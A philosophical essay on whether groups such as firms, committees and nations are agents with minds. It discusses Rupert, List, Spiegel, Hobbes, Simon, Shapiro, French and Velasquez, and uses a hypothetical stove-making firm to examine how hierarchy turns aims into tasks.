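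An individualist might respond that banks began among people who had none, so a history of banking could start from individuals alone. But those people presumably already had money, debts and contracts. To explain these too, the history would have to begin with something like the men Hobbes imagined, who spring from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no obligations to each other.

Weber's individualism is easier to defend than Popper's or Watkins's. Weber wanted to know what people think they are doing, and the teller thinks he is certifying a withdrawal for a customer of the bank. His thought is partly about the bank, and Weber's method allows that. A chapter on Lukes in *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism* makes the related criticism that he turned individualism into a linguistic question about which predicates an explanation may contain, whereas individualist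 social scientists had traditionally started from different assumptions.

The example also supports group agency less than one might expect. We cannot describe a checkmate without mentioning the rules of chess, but nobody thinks chess has goals. Similarly, we may need to mention a bank to say what its teller is doing, but we can do so without supposing that the bank itself believes or wants anything.

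### Rupert's redundancy argument

Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, accepts that groups might have some states that cause things. He doubts that they have cognitive states, which are roughly the states that help to produce intelligent behaviour. He leaves consciousness aside, partly because he thinks that it would make the case against groups too easy. In his view, the fact that we constantly talk about what companies want is not enough to show that they want anything. If groups have cognitive states, those states must explain something. His argument has three steps:

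1. If nobody can establish that group cognitive states do distinctive explanatory work, and there is no independent reason to think that they exist, we should tentatively conclude that they do not exist.
2. Nobody can currently establish this, and there is no such independent reason.
3. We should therefore tentatively conclude that group cognitive states do not exist.

Rupert supports the second step with the example of Microsoft. People have often said that the company intends to develop a new operating system. If it does have this intention, that might explain why someone called Sally has received a job offer letter, an office key and payments from an account in Microsoft's name. But Rupert thinks we can already explain all of this without an intention belonging to Microsoft itself. People in human resources talked to one another, each member of the hiring committee voted to make Sally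 an offer, and someone sent the letter.

Rupert can accept that some sentences about Microsoft's intentions are true. He compares them with the statement that the average American family consists of 3.14 people, which was roughly true when he wrote, although no family contained 0.14 of a person. Similarly, facts about its employees might make it true that Microsoft intends to develop an operating system, without the company having any cognitive state of its own.

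Lukes would point out that Rupert's explanation refers to roles throughout. A hiring committee can vote to make an offer only because the company has rules about who may hire. This shows that the explanation presupposes Microsoft as an institution, but not that Microsoft has an intention, so Rupert can accept the point about the bank teller and keep his argument.

A more important problem is that Rupert chose to explain only one hire. If Microsoft kept recruiting operating-system engineers for five years while most of its recruiters and several of its managers left, we could still explain each appointment by what particular people did. But the company's plan might show that the hiring would probably have continued with other people in the same posts, which a list of these explanations would not.

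Rupert replies to arguments from such patterns that a group-level pattern leaves nothing mysterious if it is a straightforward combination of patterns in individuals. His example is animals that divide themselves between feeding sites almost exactly in proportion to the food. If one site has 80% of the food, about 80% of the animals go there, as if the whole population were solving a problem. But a single great tit also divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found at each, so a flock of a hundred will spread itself efficiently without any group strategy.

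This is a convincing account of the birds, because each of them follows the pattern that the flock displays. By contrast, none of the recruiters at Microsoft needs to follow anything like the company's whole plan, and what each does depends on the work of people in other departments. Rupert could still insist that all the thinking goes on in individuals, but the explanation would have to include how their jobs fit together.

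### Would the argument eliminate individual minds?

Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis object that Rupert's reasoning also counts against the mental states of individuals. Neuroscientists could in principle explain Sally's behaviour entirely in terms of neurons. If a complete lower-level explanation makes higher-level states redundant, her decision to accept the job is as redundant as Microsoft's intention to hire her.

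Rupert first replies that we have independent evidence for individual minds. Each of us seems to know from our own case that we have thoughts. People are often wrong about why they did something, but this hardly shows that they have no mental states. We also predict other people's behaviour quite successfully by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Such success may be evidence for group minds too, since people predict what companies will do in the same way. Huebner (2008), in *Distributing cognition*, considers these predictions fairly reliable but agrees that their usefulness does not prove that companies literally have beliefs.

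Rupert puts more weight on another reply, which distinguishes removing duplicates within one domain from removing a whole domain. If detectives can fully explain a burglary with one burglar, they should not add a second. Giving up belief in burglars altogether and talking only about atoms would be a very different proposal. Rupert thinks Microsoft's intention is like the second burglar, because psychology already contains the intentions of Microsoft's employees, and these explain the hiring. Replacing Sally's decision with neurons would mean giving up psychology, which we have good reason to keep. Psychology describes patterns in intelligent behaviour that look like a jumble in the language of neuroscience, because many different physical states can realise the same belief.

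Huebner's version of the objection stays within psychology. He argues that an individual's mental representations often depend on representations in the mind's subsystems, and that group representations can arise in a similar way. For example, a person may see a bus because part of their visual system already represents a bus. If we should reject a group's representations because they duplicate its members', it seems we should reject the person's representation of the bus too.

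Rupert accepts this consequence. He thinks an individual's cognition is the activity of the mechanisms inside that individual, with no additional states of the whole person. But this makes his case against groups harder to state. If Sally's decision can be the activity of her parts, a defender of group cognition can say that Microsoft's intention is the activity of its staff, files and procedures, and so is no more a duplicate than her decision is. To resist this, Rupert needs to show that the parts of a company are not organised in the way cognition requires. He says a cognitive state must belong to a relatively lasting and integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behaviour. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether any groups contain such a set, apart from the ones inside their members, but he is not optimistic.

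List believes social science provides the independent evidence Rupert asks for. Some of the best theories of how firms behave in markets treat them as agents with beliefs and desires. We should normally believe in the things our best theories refer to, so we should provisionally believe in group agents.

Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, replies that a firm's "beliefs" may not be the same kind of thing as a person's, just as "jade" refers to two different minerals. Groups do not learn alphabet songs or put their babies down for naps, and it would not be surprising if such different behaviour came from different kinds of states. According to functionalism, which List and Pettit accept, a state is a belief because of its place in a network with other states. In humans, this network includes perception, fear, hope and memory. Rupert doubts that any theory of courts or political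 organisations describes a network with a similar structure.

This is a reasonable doubt about whether groups share our cognitive states, but it does less damage to the claim that some groups are agents. Pettit's table-top robot has no hopes or fears either, yet it meets List and Pettit's definition of an agent. One can agree with Rupert that this definition is too schematic to show that people and groups have the same kind of states, and still use it to ask which groups are agents.

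### When a majority makes the difference

Individualists can also argue that a group's properties never cause anything, because the people in it do all the causing. Philosophers of mind call this worry the causal exclusion problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the underlying principle that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. If the firing of Sally's neurons was enough to make her sign the contract, her decision seems to have had no effect. If the votes of particular people were enough to pass a motion, the majority may seem to have had no effect either.

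List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, reply that this depends on what a cause is. For them, a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. Roughly, the effect occurs when the cause is present, and would not have occurred if the cause had been absent and everything else had been as similar as possible. Suppose someone winces in pain. If the exact pattern of activity in their brain had been absent, a slightly different pattern might have produced the same pain and wince. In that case the pain, rather than the exact pattern, made the difference to the wince.

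Suppose a tennis club's five-member committee decides by simple majority, nobody abstains, and the club will hire builders to resurface its courts if the motion passes. The members can vote in 32 different ways, 16 of which produce a majority for yes. Of these 16, ten have three votes in favour, five have four, and one has all five.

Anna, Bilal, Chloe and Dan voted yes, Emma voted no, and the builders arrived in May. Under the committee's rule, this exact pattern of votes was enough to bring them. But if any one person had voted differently, the result would have been three to two or five to nil, and the builders would still have come. The majority made the difference, rather than the exact pattern or any single vote, because without a majority the motion would have failed.

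Suppose that Dan had joined Emma in voting no, making the vote three to two. Whether the exact pattern of votes made a difference then depends on who might have changed their mind. If only Chloe might have, the nearest alternative was a defeat, so the exact pattern made a difference as well as the majority. If only Emma might have, the nearest alternative was a larger majority, and the exact pattern made no difference. This fits List and Menzies's conclusion that whether the exclusion principle holds depends on the facts of the case. They also argue that one version of the principle supports higher-level causes. In the vote of four to one, for example, it excludes the exact pattern from the explanation, not the majority.

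The individualist can answer that a majority is itself a fact about individuals, since "a majority voted yes" means that at least three of these five people did. Watkins had already allowed the individuals in an explanation to remain anonymous, so he could accept that it does not matter who voted which way. The committee example therefore counts against explanations that list every individual's vote, but not against individualism in general. Lukes could still point out that a raised hand is a vote only because of the club's rules, but that point is about institutions, and the example of majorities does not strengthen it.

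In a 2013 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Christian List and Kai Spiekermann give stricter conditions for when social scientists need group-level explanations. The system must be describable at both the individual and the group level. The group-level property must be realisable by so many combinations of individual facts that redescribing it in terms of individuals is not feasible. And the property must have its effect whichever combination realises it.

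The tennis committee does not meet the condition about redescription, since "at least three of them voted yes" is a good redescription. A larger committee would not meet it either, because the condition depends on whether a short description in terms of individuals exists, not on how many combinations there are. A committee of 25 can pass a motion in more than sixteen million ways, but "at least thirteen of them voted yes" covers them all.

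List and Spiekermann's own example is the hypothesis that democracies do not go to war with one another, which political scientists typically explain by saying that democratic institutions favour cooperation and compromise. Countries can have such institutions in very many ways, and there seems to be no formula about individuals comparable to "at least three of them voted yes". An individualist could say that this reflects only the limits of our knowledge, and Watkins would presumably have called the explanation half-way. But even a complete account of what every citizen and minister did could leave us unable to see what the peace depended on.

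If the hypothesis is true, being democratic is a group-level cause, but that does not make a democracy an agent. An icy road causes accidents whatever the exact arrangement of its ice crystals, yet it has no goals. To show that a group is an agent, one would have to show that the states that make the difference are representations and goals. List and Menzies's argument removes an obstacle to this, because it shows that such states could be causes even though individuals realise them.

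### Synchronised individuals instead of nations

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, thinks we should stop regarding nations as collective persons. When people say that Russia is an aggressor and deserves sanctions, they may suppose that a single agent called Russia bears the responsibility. In Spiegel's view, there are only individuals who synchronise to wage an illegal war. Synchronising means bringing their intentions into line, openly or tacitly, so that they can act together.

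Spiegel bases this account on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Tomasello hypothesizes that about two million years ago, early humans had to hunt together or starve, and they learned to form common goals with partners they knew personally. Chimpanzees also hunt monkeys in groups, but each seems to want the prey for itself. By about 150,000 years ago, human groups were becoming too large for everyone to know everyone else, so people came to rely on conventions that everyone in their culture was expected to know. Tomasello sometimes calls the cooperating partners a "we", but Spiegel reads this as shorthand for what the individuals do.

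Spiegel treats a collective intention as the result of combining individual ones, like the individualist who counts votes. If some hunters want to chase hares and others antelopes, and they cannot do both, they might follow the majority. The individuals have then made a decision together, and there is no need to add a further agent that made it.

Much of Spiegel's paper replies to List and Pettit, who argue that treating a group as one agent often makes its behaviour simpler to describe and explain. Spiegel answers that a convenient description does not prove that an additional thing exists. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, are simpler to use than the mechanics of every particle, although they reduce to it. But this comparison helps Spiegel less than it may seem to, since the temperature of a gas is real even though it is reducible. List and Pettit also point out that majority votes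 on connected questions can contradict each other, which they think forces a group to develop "a mind of its own". Spiegel thinks that such a group may simply have failed to form a joint view, or may need a better way of combining its members' opinions.

List and Pettit's other argument is that holding a group responsible gives its members a reason to change how it works, even when the individual culprits are also to blame. American regulators, for example, fined Facebook around five billion dollars after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company collected data from about 87 million Facebook users without their consent. Spiegel objects that a fine always hurts individuals, and often the wrong ones, such as an employee who knew nothing about the data but loses a job when profits fall. Spiegel would prefer rules that make organisations transparent and assign responsibility to particular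 people in advance.

Even if Spiegel is right that fining companies is unfair, it does not follow that companies are not agents. We could think that a company is an agent and still object to a punishment that falls mainly on its junior staff. We could also support fines because they work, without believing in group agents. Spiegel makes the second point too, arguing that the usefulness of a legal practice does not establish that a collective person exists.

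The disagreement about existence is also narrower than Spiegel's language suggests. List and Pettit think that suitably organised individuals can together meet the conditions for being an agent, as suitably connected motors and receptors do in Pettit's robot. They do not believe that Russia exists independently of Russians. Saying that there are only synchronised individuals does not refute their view, just as saying that there are only synchronised motors would not show that the robot is not an agent. To refute it, one would have to show that individuals organised in this way do not meet the conditions.

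Synchronisation also describes some groups better than others. Spiegel holds that all members must share, if only tacitly, at least the intention to belong to the group. Hunters chasing an antelope clearly do. But most Russians are citizens because they were born in Russia, and some of them oppose the war. If staying in the country counts as tacit agreement, the requirement excludes very few people. Spiegel also supposes that some of Facebook's employees knew nothing about what was happening to users' data. Their ordinary work may have helped make it possible, even though they had not brought their intentions into line with those of the people who knew. Individualists still have to explain how people's work can serve a plan that somebody else made and that they may never have heard of.

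## How a chain of command produces an organisation's behaviour

Most organisations use authority to get people to serve a plan they did not make. Someone entitled to set an aim divides it into tasks and gives them to others, who may divide them again, until each task is small enough that a person can do it without knowing what it is for. This seems to support the individualist, because an aim that people attribute to a company may turn out to belong to whoever runs it. But hierarchies with the same formal structure can work very differently, and the person at the top accounts for much less of the organisation's behaviour in some than in others.

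### A firm of thirteen people

Imagine a firm that makes wood-burning stoves and consists of a director, three managers and nine staff. In January, the director, who owns the firm, reads that the legal limit on smoke will fall the following year. She decides that by 1 October the firm will be selling a stove that meets the new limit and costs less than £900.

She gives each manager part of this aim. The design manager has until the end of April to produce a design that passes the smoke test. The production manager has to make 600 stoves by mid-September for no more than £400 each. The sales manager has to persuade forty shops to stock them. The managers then divide the work among their staff. In design, one person tests prototypes, another draws the parts and another fills in the certification forms. Production has a buyer, a welder and a packer. In sales, one person visits shops, another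 writes the instruction manual and another books lorries.

By the time the aim reaches the buyer, it has become an instruction to find steel plate of a certain thickness for no more than £90 a stove, delivered by 1 June. The buyer has never heard of the smoke limit and could do the job just as well if the steel were for safes.

| People | What they decide | What they know of the overall aim |
|---|---|---|
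| Director | What the firm will sell, at what price and by when | All of it, and the reasons for it |
| Three managers | How their own department will do its part | All of it, but little about how the other departments will do theirs |
| The tester and the person who visits shops | Which prototypes pass; which shops to approach | All of it, because it affects what they test and promise |
| The other seven staff | How to do one job | Only their own task |

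So six people know the overall aim, while seven know only their own tasks. Someone can know the aim without wanting to achieve it. The tester understands the whole plan, but she has found another job and doesn't care what happens in October. The packer is proud of the firm and wants it to do well, but nobody has told him about the new stove.

People can also know an organisation's aim, share it and still lose sight of it in their work. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* describes Kira, a composite of several real people, who is assistant head of a university's diversity office. Kira believes in the office's goals but spends most days answering emails, attending meetings and reading reports, and has trouble seeing how any of this work furthers those goals. The paper argues that members of large organisations often find their organisation's goals hard to reach from their position,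 and cannot revise them.

### Why the director's decision counts as the firm's

If the packer decided that the firm would make bread ovens, nothing would happen. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) explains this kind of difference by comparing a representative to an actor on a stage. The actor's words belong to somebody else, whom Hobbes calls the author, and authority is the right to act that the author gives the actor. Someone who authorises an attorney to buy a house must honour the contract as if he had signed it himself, unless the attorney went beyond the authority he was given.

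A multitude becomes one person, in Hobbes's sense, when a single representative acts for all of them with the consent of each. They are one because of "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented". They remain many people, each of whom is an author of what the representative does. Hobbes makes the sovereign a representative of this kind, with almost unlimited authority. When the sovereign declares war, every subject has to regard the declaration as his own act.

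Hobbes can therefore explain how a state acts without assuming that its people share a mind. His account also shows why having a representative does not make something an agent. An overseer can act on behalf of a hospital or a bridge, but Hobbes points out that neither can authorise anybody, so the overseer's authority must come from the people who own or govern them.

The stove firm fits Hobbes's account only loosely, since none of the staff chose the director. Weber's account in *Economy and Society* depends less on consent, and is about what has to happen for an order to have any effect rather than whose act it is when a representative acts. For Weber, a group that restricts who may join is an organisation when particular people, a chief and usually an administrative staff, enforce its rules. It lasts only as long as they are likely to go on doing so. In the stove firm, the director is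 the chief and the managers are her administrative staff. If the managers stopped passing on her instructions and nobody else enforced the rules, the firm would no longer be an organisation in Weber's sense, even if all thirteen people still came to work.

### How an aim becomes a task

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the economist Herbert Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, some about what is worth achieving and others about the facts. A superior who gives an order rarely makes the subordinate's whole decision. She supplies some of the premises, and the subordinate adds others and works out what to do.

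The buyer, for example, starts from a thickness, a price and a date. The director's price of £900 led to the production limit of £400, from which the production manager worked out the limit of £90 for steel. The buyer knows which suppliers are reliable and what they are charging this month, and he uses this to choose a mill in Sheffield. Neither the director nor the production manager has ever thought about that mill, but the choice serves the director's aim because her aim limited his options.

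Simon says a subordinate accepts authority when he lets a superior's decision guide him without examining its merits himself. He does this only within limits, so the buyer will work to a budget he considers too low but would refuse an order to steal the steel. Simon also observed that the people at the top of an organisation do not carry out its physical work, just as a fire chief does not put out the fire and the director of the stove firm cannot weld.

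This explains how someone can contribute to a plan he has never heard of, which was the difficulty with Spiegel's idea of synchronised individuals. The buyer does not need to bring his intentions into line with the director's, because the limits on his task have already largely aligned them. But the director's intention also explains less about the stove than it first seemed to, since many of the premises behind the finished product came from people below her.

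### Acting in the firm's name

When the sales manager signs a contract to supply 200 stoves to a chain of hardware shops, the firm has agreed to deliver them, even though the welder who will have to make them knows nothing about it. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one person's signature can count as the act of a whole group. The group must authorise the proxy's role, and the people it deals with must accept that what the proxy does in this role counts as the group's act. The packer has no such role, so the firm would not have agreed to anything if the packer had signed instead.

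Proxies often have discretion. Ludwig imagines a club that lets its president hire the office staff. When the president hires John Smith and Mary Jones, the club hires them, although its members intended only that the president should hire somebody. Proxies may also have the power to appoint other proxies, so a group can do things that most of its members don't know about. We sometimes use different verbs for the proxy's act and the group's. The Senate ratifies a treaty, for example, but the United States enters into it. But when a spokesperson announces redundancies, we say that the company announced them too, and using the same verb for both makes it easy to imagine the company as a second speaker.

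Ludwig thinks none of this requires a group-level agent, only individuals who accept a set of roles and act in them. Another of Ludwig's papers, *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), takes the same deflationary approach to corporations, which people often credit with goals of their own because they outlast the people who work in them.

Ludwig also holds that every member contributes to what the proxies do. People who join an organisation accept its structure, as someone can accept a contract without reading the fine print, and the proxies' powers depend on this acceptance. This is convincing for a club, whose members can usually take away their president's power to hire, but the packer has no such control over the sales manager's power to sign contracts. If he dislikes a contract, he can only complain or leave. His acceptance helps to keep the firm going, but calling him an agent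 of the contract stretches the word "agent". Ludwig's main point does not depend on this claim. As he notes, even if some members contributed nothing to the proxies' authority, the group would still consist only of individuals acting in roles.

### Working for an aim one does not share

The tester does not care whether the stove succeeds. This is a problem for accounts of acting together, like Bratman's, that require each person to intend the joint result. Shapiro (2011) objects in *Massively Shared Agency* that factories and conscript armies could hardly exist if they needed this much commitment from everyone.

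Shapiro imagines that Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them. Abel tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to repaint it. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will be paid anyway. If Baker had intended that the two of them paint the house, he would have picked up a brush, told Abel or tried to change Charlie's mind. Yet if Charlie stays and finishes the job, Shapiro thinks the two men will have intentionally painted the house together.

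Baker and Charlie share a plan. Shapiro says a large group shares a plan for an activity if somebody designed the plan so that members could carry out the activity by following it, and most members accept it. Accepting the plan means doing one's own part and letting others do theirs, whatever those parts turn out to be. Members don't have to know the whole plan, as long as they could find out the parts that concern them and the people they are likely to deal with. They also have to settle their conflicts openly and peacefully.

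Authority makes coordination easier. If Baker and Charlie both want the ladder, they don't have to bargain over it, because Abel can decide. An organisation whose members don't care about its aim will probably need detailed instructions and people to check that members follow them. Shapiro describes the designer's job as supplying enough plans and procedures that uncommitted people act the same way as committed ones.

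One could object that Baker and Charlie did not paint the house together, but each did a job for Abel. The objection is right under the definition of joint action used here, which requires a shared goal. Shapiro sees some of this difficulty in larger cases. He thinks it odd to say that a bookkeeper for AT&T in Omaha works together with a telephone line installer in Los Angeles when neither knows that the other exists, and he prefers to say that both participate in the same activity. A hierarchy can coordinate people who are not acting jointly. Such coordination does not make them a group agent either, because the only aim they serve may be Abel's.

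### When the director leaves

Suppose the director retires at the end of March and leaves the firm to a nephew who never visits. For six months nobody is in overall charge. But the managers keep to her timetable, the £90 limit is still on the buyer's purchasing form, and the stove is in the shops on 1 October.

Shapiro describes the arrangements that make this possible. If friends on a sailing trip agree to obey a particular person as captain, they have to choose again when that person leaves. If they agree instead to obey whoever is the most experienced sailor on board, they have created an office, like the head chef's post in a restaurant. They can also agree that a captain's orders stand until a later captain cancels them, just as a new American president does not have to reissue earlier presidents' orders. Rules can also make the intentions of the person in authority irrelevant. A bank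 manager who stamps a loan application "Approved" has approved the loan, whatever she was thinking about. Such arrangements can keep a project going longer than anyone's career. The masons who laid the foundations of the Cathedral of Saint John the Divine in New York in the late nineteenth century took part in the same project as masons who worked on it a century later.

With the director gone, five people in the firm still know the overall aim, so an individualist can say that it belongs to them. But suppose these five leave too, one at a time, and each successor receives only a folder of instructions. The stove might still reach the shops on time, although nobody in the firm could say why it had to be there by October or cost less than £900. The aim would then exist only in the deadlines, price limits and test requirements.

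The individualist can answer that the director's intention still explains what happened, just as a dead man's wishes explain who inherits his house. This is a good answer as long as nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the price of steel rises by a third in May, so that the plate for each stove costs £120. If the limit on the form stays at £90, the buyer can't buy any steel and production stops. The firm then resembles Pettit's sunflower, which keeps turning towards the light but can't do much else. But if the staff also hold a monthly meeting to compare costs with the planned price and adjust the limits, they may save £30 elsewhere, perhaps by giving up the brass handles. The retired director never considered this, so although her intention can explain what the staff were trying to achieve, we need the meeting to explain how they achieved it.

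### When subordinates correct the director

Now suppose the director stays. In April, the tester reports that the design produces too much smoke when the wood is slightly damp. The director wants to launch the stove anyway and fix the problem later. But years ago she made a rule that no model leaves the building without the tester's signature. The tester refuses to sign, the design manager supports the refusal, and the director gives way. After some argument, the director and managers agree to launch an improved stove in December for £940.

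Nobody wanted this result at first. The director wanted October and £900, the design manager wanted to wait until spring, and the sales manager would have accepted almost anything before the cold weather. The December launch is a compromise, so the plan no longer comes from the director alone. But the director and managers may each have adopted it, just as people who compromise on a restaurant all intend to go there even though each would prefer to eat somewhere else. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, describes a corporation whose sales target is a compromise that differs from the aims of all its managers and board members. He concludes that the target is the corporation's aim and that no member shares it. That does not follow from the compromise alone, because the members may have adopted the target once they agreed on it.

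It also matters whether subordinates correct a fact or change the aim. The tester corrected the director about a fact, and the director had a reason to listen because she wanted to sell a clean stove. If the staff had persuaded her to make heat pumps instead of stoves, they would have changed the aim.

Simon recognised that authority can run upwards in this way. An executive who follows a secretary's recommendation on filing cabinets without examining it is accepting the secretary's authority on that subject. The director does the same whenever she relies on test results that she can't check. An organisation chart would not show this, because it would look the same whether the director listened to the tester or ignored her.

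### Huebner's first principle

Bryce Huebner defends the possibility of group minds in *Macrocognition* (2013), but his opening principles rule out many candidates. The first is that we should not posit a collective mind where a group's behaviour results from a structure set up to achieve the aims of "a few powerful and/or intelligent people". Blomberg (2014), in a review of the book, takes this to mean organisations whose intelligence comes entirely from the deliberation and decisions of those few. We would gain nothing by treating such an organisation as an agent, because we could explain its behaviour just as well by treating the few as agents using a tool. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* similarly sets dictatorships aside as a borderline case of group agency.

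The principle covers the stove firm if the director works out everything important and the others merely carry it out. How much else it covers depends on how it is read. Huebner's wording refers to the purpose for which people set up a structure. Most founders of companies have their own aims, so on a literal reading the principle would permanently exclude most companies. Blomberg's reading concerns where the intelligence comes from, which can change. On that reading, the firm falls under the principle while the director does all the thinking, but no longer does once the tester's results and the monthly meeting start to shape the plan. This reading is better because the founder's purpose may have little to do with how an organisation works fifty years later.

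The principle gives a reason to deny that an organisation has a collective mind, but an organisation it does not apply to may still lack one. It also does not specify how many people count as a few. If the director and her three managers do all the firm's thinking, they are still a small group, but their discussions may produce plans that none of them would have produced alone.

An organisation's goals and its information may also come from different places. One of Huebner's examples of a genuine cognitive system is a navigation team on a US Navy ship, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied in the 1980s. When the ship was close to land, about five people had to work out its position every few minutes. Two of them sighted landmarks through telescopic instruments and reported the directions by telephone. Another wrote the figures in a log, and a plotter drew the lines of sight on a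 chart, where they crossed at the ship's position. Hutchins called each step trivial for the person who performed it. A navy is a strict hierarchy, and the ship's destination presumably came from the top, but the team worked out its position together rather than receiving it from a senior officer.

Huebner says that no member of the crew represents the ship's location. Blomberg points out that the plotter arguably does, since the plotter looks at the crossed lines and takes them to show where the ship is. Blomberg accepts that the lines may also function within the team as a bee's dance does in a colony, but considers this a modest conclusion. It does not show that the team understands the chart as the plotter does.

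### Two ways of reducing a firm to its members

A sceptic about group minds might combine two objections that depend on different facts about a group, and the facts that strengthen one tend to weaken the other. The first is Chalmers's objection that a group's abilities come largely from its members and only slightly from the relations between them. Applied to a company, the sceptic might say it is clever only because its employees are. The second appeals to hierarchy, and is that the company only does what its boss wants.

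A chain of command is a relation between people, since a manager must have someone to manage. So the more an organisation's abilities depend on its chain of command, the more they depend on relations between its members, and the weaker Chalmers's objection becomes.

The relations in a hierarchy can contribute a lot to an organisation's behaviour even when there are few of them, because having fewer connections makes each one more important. The stove firm's thirteen people form 78 possible pairs but have only twelve reporting lines. If orders travel only along those lines, a quarrel between the director and the production manager cuts four people off from the plan. Two people could fall out without much effect if all thirteen talked to one another as equals, because messages could still reach them through the others.

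Someone who appeals to hierarchy can accept all this. On this view, the chain of command may matter enormously because it is how the director gets her way. We can then explain what the firm does by what she wanted and how she got other people to do it. An additional intention belonging to the firm would be unnecessary, like the second burglar in Rupert's example. This reduces the firm to one person, or a few, but the relations between its members still matter.

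Suppose the director has divided the work into steps so simple that anyone could learn one in a morning. The staff bring little skill, and most of what the firm can do beyond what the director could do alone comes from how she has arranged them. Chalmers's objection is weak here, but the case for reducing the firm to its director is strong. Suppose instead that nine gifted craftsmen each make stoves more or less as they please, while the director pays the bills. Most of the firm's abilities then come from its members, as Chalmers's objection requires, but nobody could explain the stoves by what the director wanted.

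A defender of Chalmers's objection might reply that in the firm with simple steps, the intelligence is still a member's own, because the director designed the steps. This is true of the firm's planning, which is only as good as hers, but not of its capacity to make 600 stoves by September, since she could not make one without help. The reply is stronger in the debate about consciousness than in the debate about agency, because planning seems more relevant to consciousness than welding does, while an agent also has to be able to act.

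Reducing this firm of thirteen to its director is an odd kind of individualism, since it leaves out the other twelve people. In *Plural Action*, Schmid (2009) objects that attributing a group's action to its leaders seems to bypass the agency of everyone else who took part. Unlike his torch, the welder understood an instruction, decided how to follow it and could have refused. An individualist can treat the director as the source of the plan, but has to mention the welder to explain why the stove exists.

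Neither argument works well when the tasks are simple and nobody knows the whole plan. If the director and everyone else who knew the plan have left, and their successors are working from folders, the members' own abilities explain little of what the firm can do, and the firm can no longer be reduced to someone at the top. That alone does not make the firm an agent. A rise in the price of steel would still bring it to a halt, unless its procedures included a way to detect the change and revise the plan.

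## How purposes are attributed to organisations

Someone who buys a stove from the firm of thirteen can't tell whether the firm's aims come from the director, an argument among the managers or a folder of old instructions. Customers, journalists and judges still talk about what the firm wants, so they need a way to decide which of the things people do at work count as the firm's actions. The philosopher Peter French proposed one in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979).

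### French's internal decision structure

French wanted to show that a sentence about what a company intended can be more than shorthand for what its directors intended. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is an organisation chart, which sets out the posts, who reports to whom and who is responsible for what. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. Some are procedural, such as requiring a higher level to ratify what a lower level has agreed. Others are the corporation's basic policies, which its decisions must fit.

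French's example is Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. If three executives read reports from their staff and vote to join, the event can be described as three people raising their hands. But the company's organisation chart gives them the power to decide such matters, they have followed the procedure, and joining fits the company's policy of seeking profit. French concludes that the same event can also be truly described as the company joining the cartel for its own reason. Even if one executive voted yes to please a colleague and another to get to lunch, the company's reason would still come from its policy.

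French's account goes further than Ludwig's account of proxies, which explains how an official's act can count as a group's act but gives the group no reasons of its own. But if a corporate decision has to fit company policy, a board that approves a bribe against its written rules has not made one, and no company could intend what its rulebook forbids. French could reply that a company's real policy is the one its staff follow. We would then have to find out how people in the company behave, and the organisation chart and the rulebook may be a poor guide to that.

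### Velasquez's objection

Manuel Velasquez rejected French's conclusion in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). Velasquez holds that people are morally responsible for an act when they form the intention to do it and carry it out by moving their own bodies, which they control directly. A corporation acts only through the bodily movements of its members, who control those movements. Because both the intention and the movements belong to people, he concludes that the responsibility does too.

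On this view, French's rules change how we classify an act but not who performs it. Under the rules of football, kicking a ball between two posts counts as a goal for the team, but the striker, not the team, kicked it and meant to. Velasquez shares Spiegel's worry that punishing a company hurts innocent employees, and adds that the people who did wrong may use the company to escape blame.

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) replies to this kind of argument that a person's actions depend on the visual cortex, the cerebellum and the muscles, but none of these is the agent performing them. List adds that even if a system that was itself an agent did the cerebellum's work, the person would still be the one acting. Similarly, a company's actions can depend entirely on its members and still be the company's.

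The analogy shows that a whole can be an agent even when it has agents as parts, but not that companies are agents, because it assumes that a company is related to its staff as a person is to a cerebellum. It is also compatible with much of Velasquez's view. If the substitute cerebellum understood that it was helping to fire a gun at somebody, and could have refused, we would blame it too. List accepts this for companies, and thinks that managers, directors and even founders can be responsible for the parts they knowingly play. Velasquez and List disagree about whether the company bears any responsibility beyond that of these individuals.

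Velasquez's requirement is also about moral responsibility, which has stricter conditions than agency. List and Pettit's definition does not require an agent to act through parts that have no intentions of their own.

### What people mean when they say what a company wants

French thought he was explaining something that people already say. Psychologists and philosophers have tested what they mean by it.

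In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corp., on a scale from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Some sentences said that the company decided, wanted or intended something, and others said that it had experiences such as great joy. The sentences about deciding and wanting averaged above 6, while the one about feeling excruciating pain averaged about 2. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are willing to attribute thoughts and aims to groups, but not experiences.

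They also found that people would accept that Acme was upset about a court ruling, but not that it was feeling upset. Apart from the word "feeling", the sentences also differed in context, since only the first said what Acme was upset about. When Adam Arico (2010) supplied such context in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, people were more willing to accept sentences about a company's feelings.

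A sentence can also sound natural without anyone taking it literally, as when a commentator says the bond market judged the budget harshly. Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols (2013) argued in *Thinking things and feeling things* that people who accept sentences about a group's mental states tend to be thinking of its members. If so, the ratings for Acme don't show that people believe in group minds that can think but not feel.

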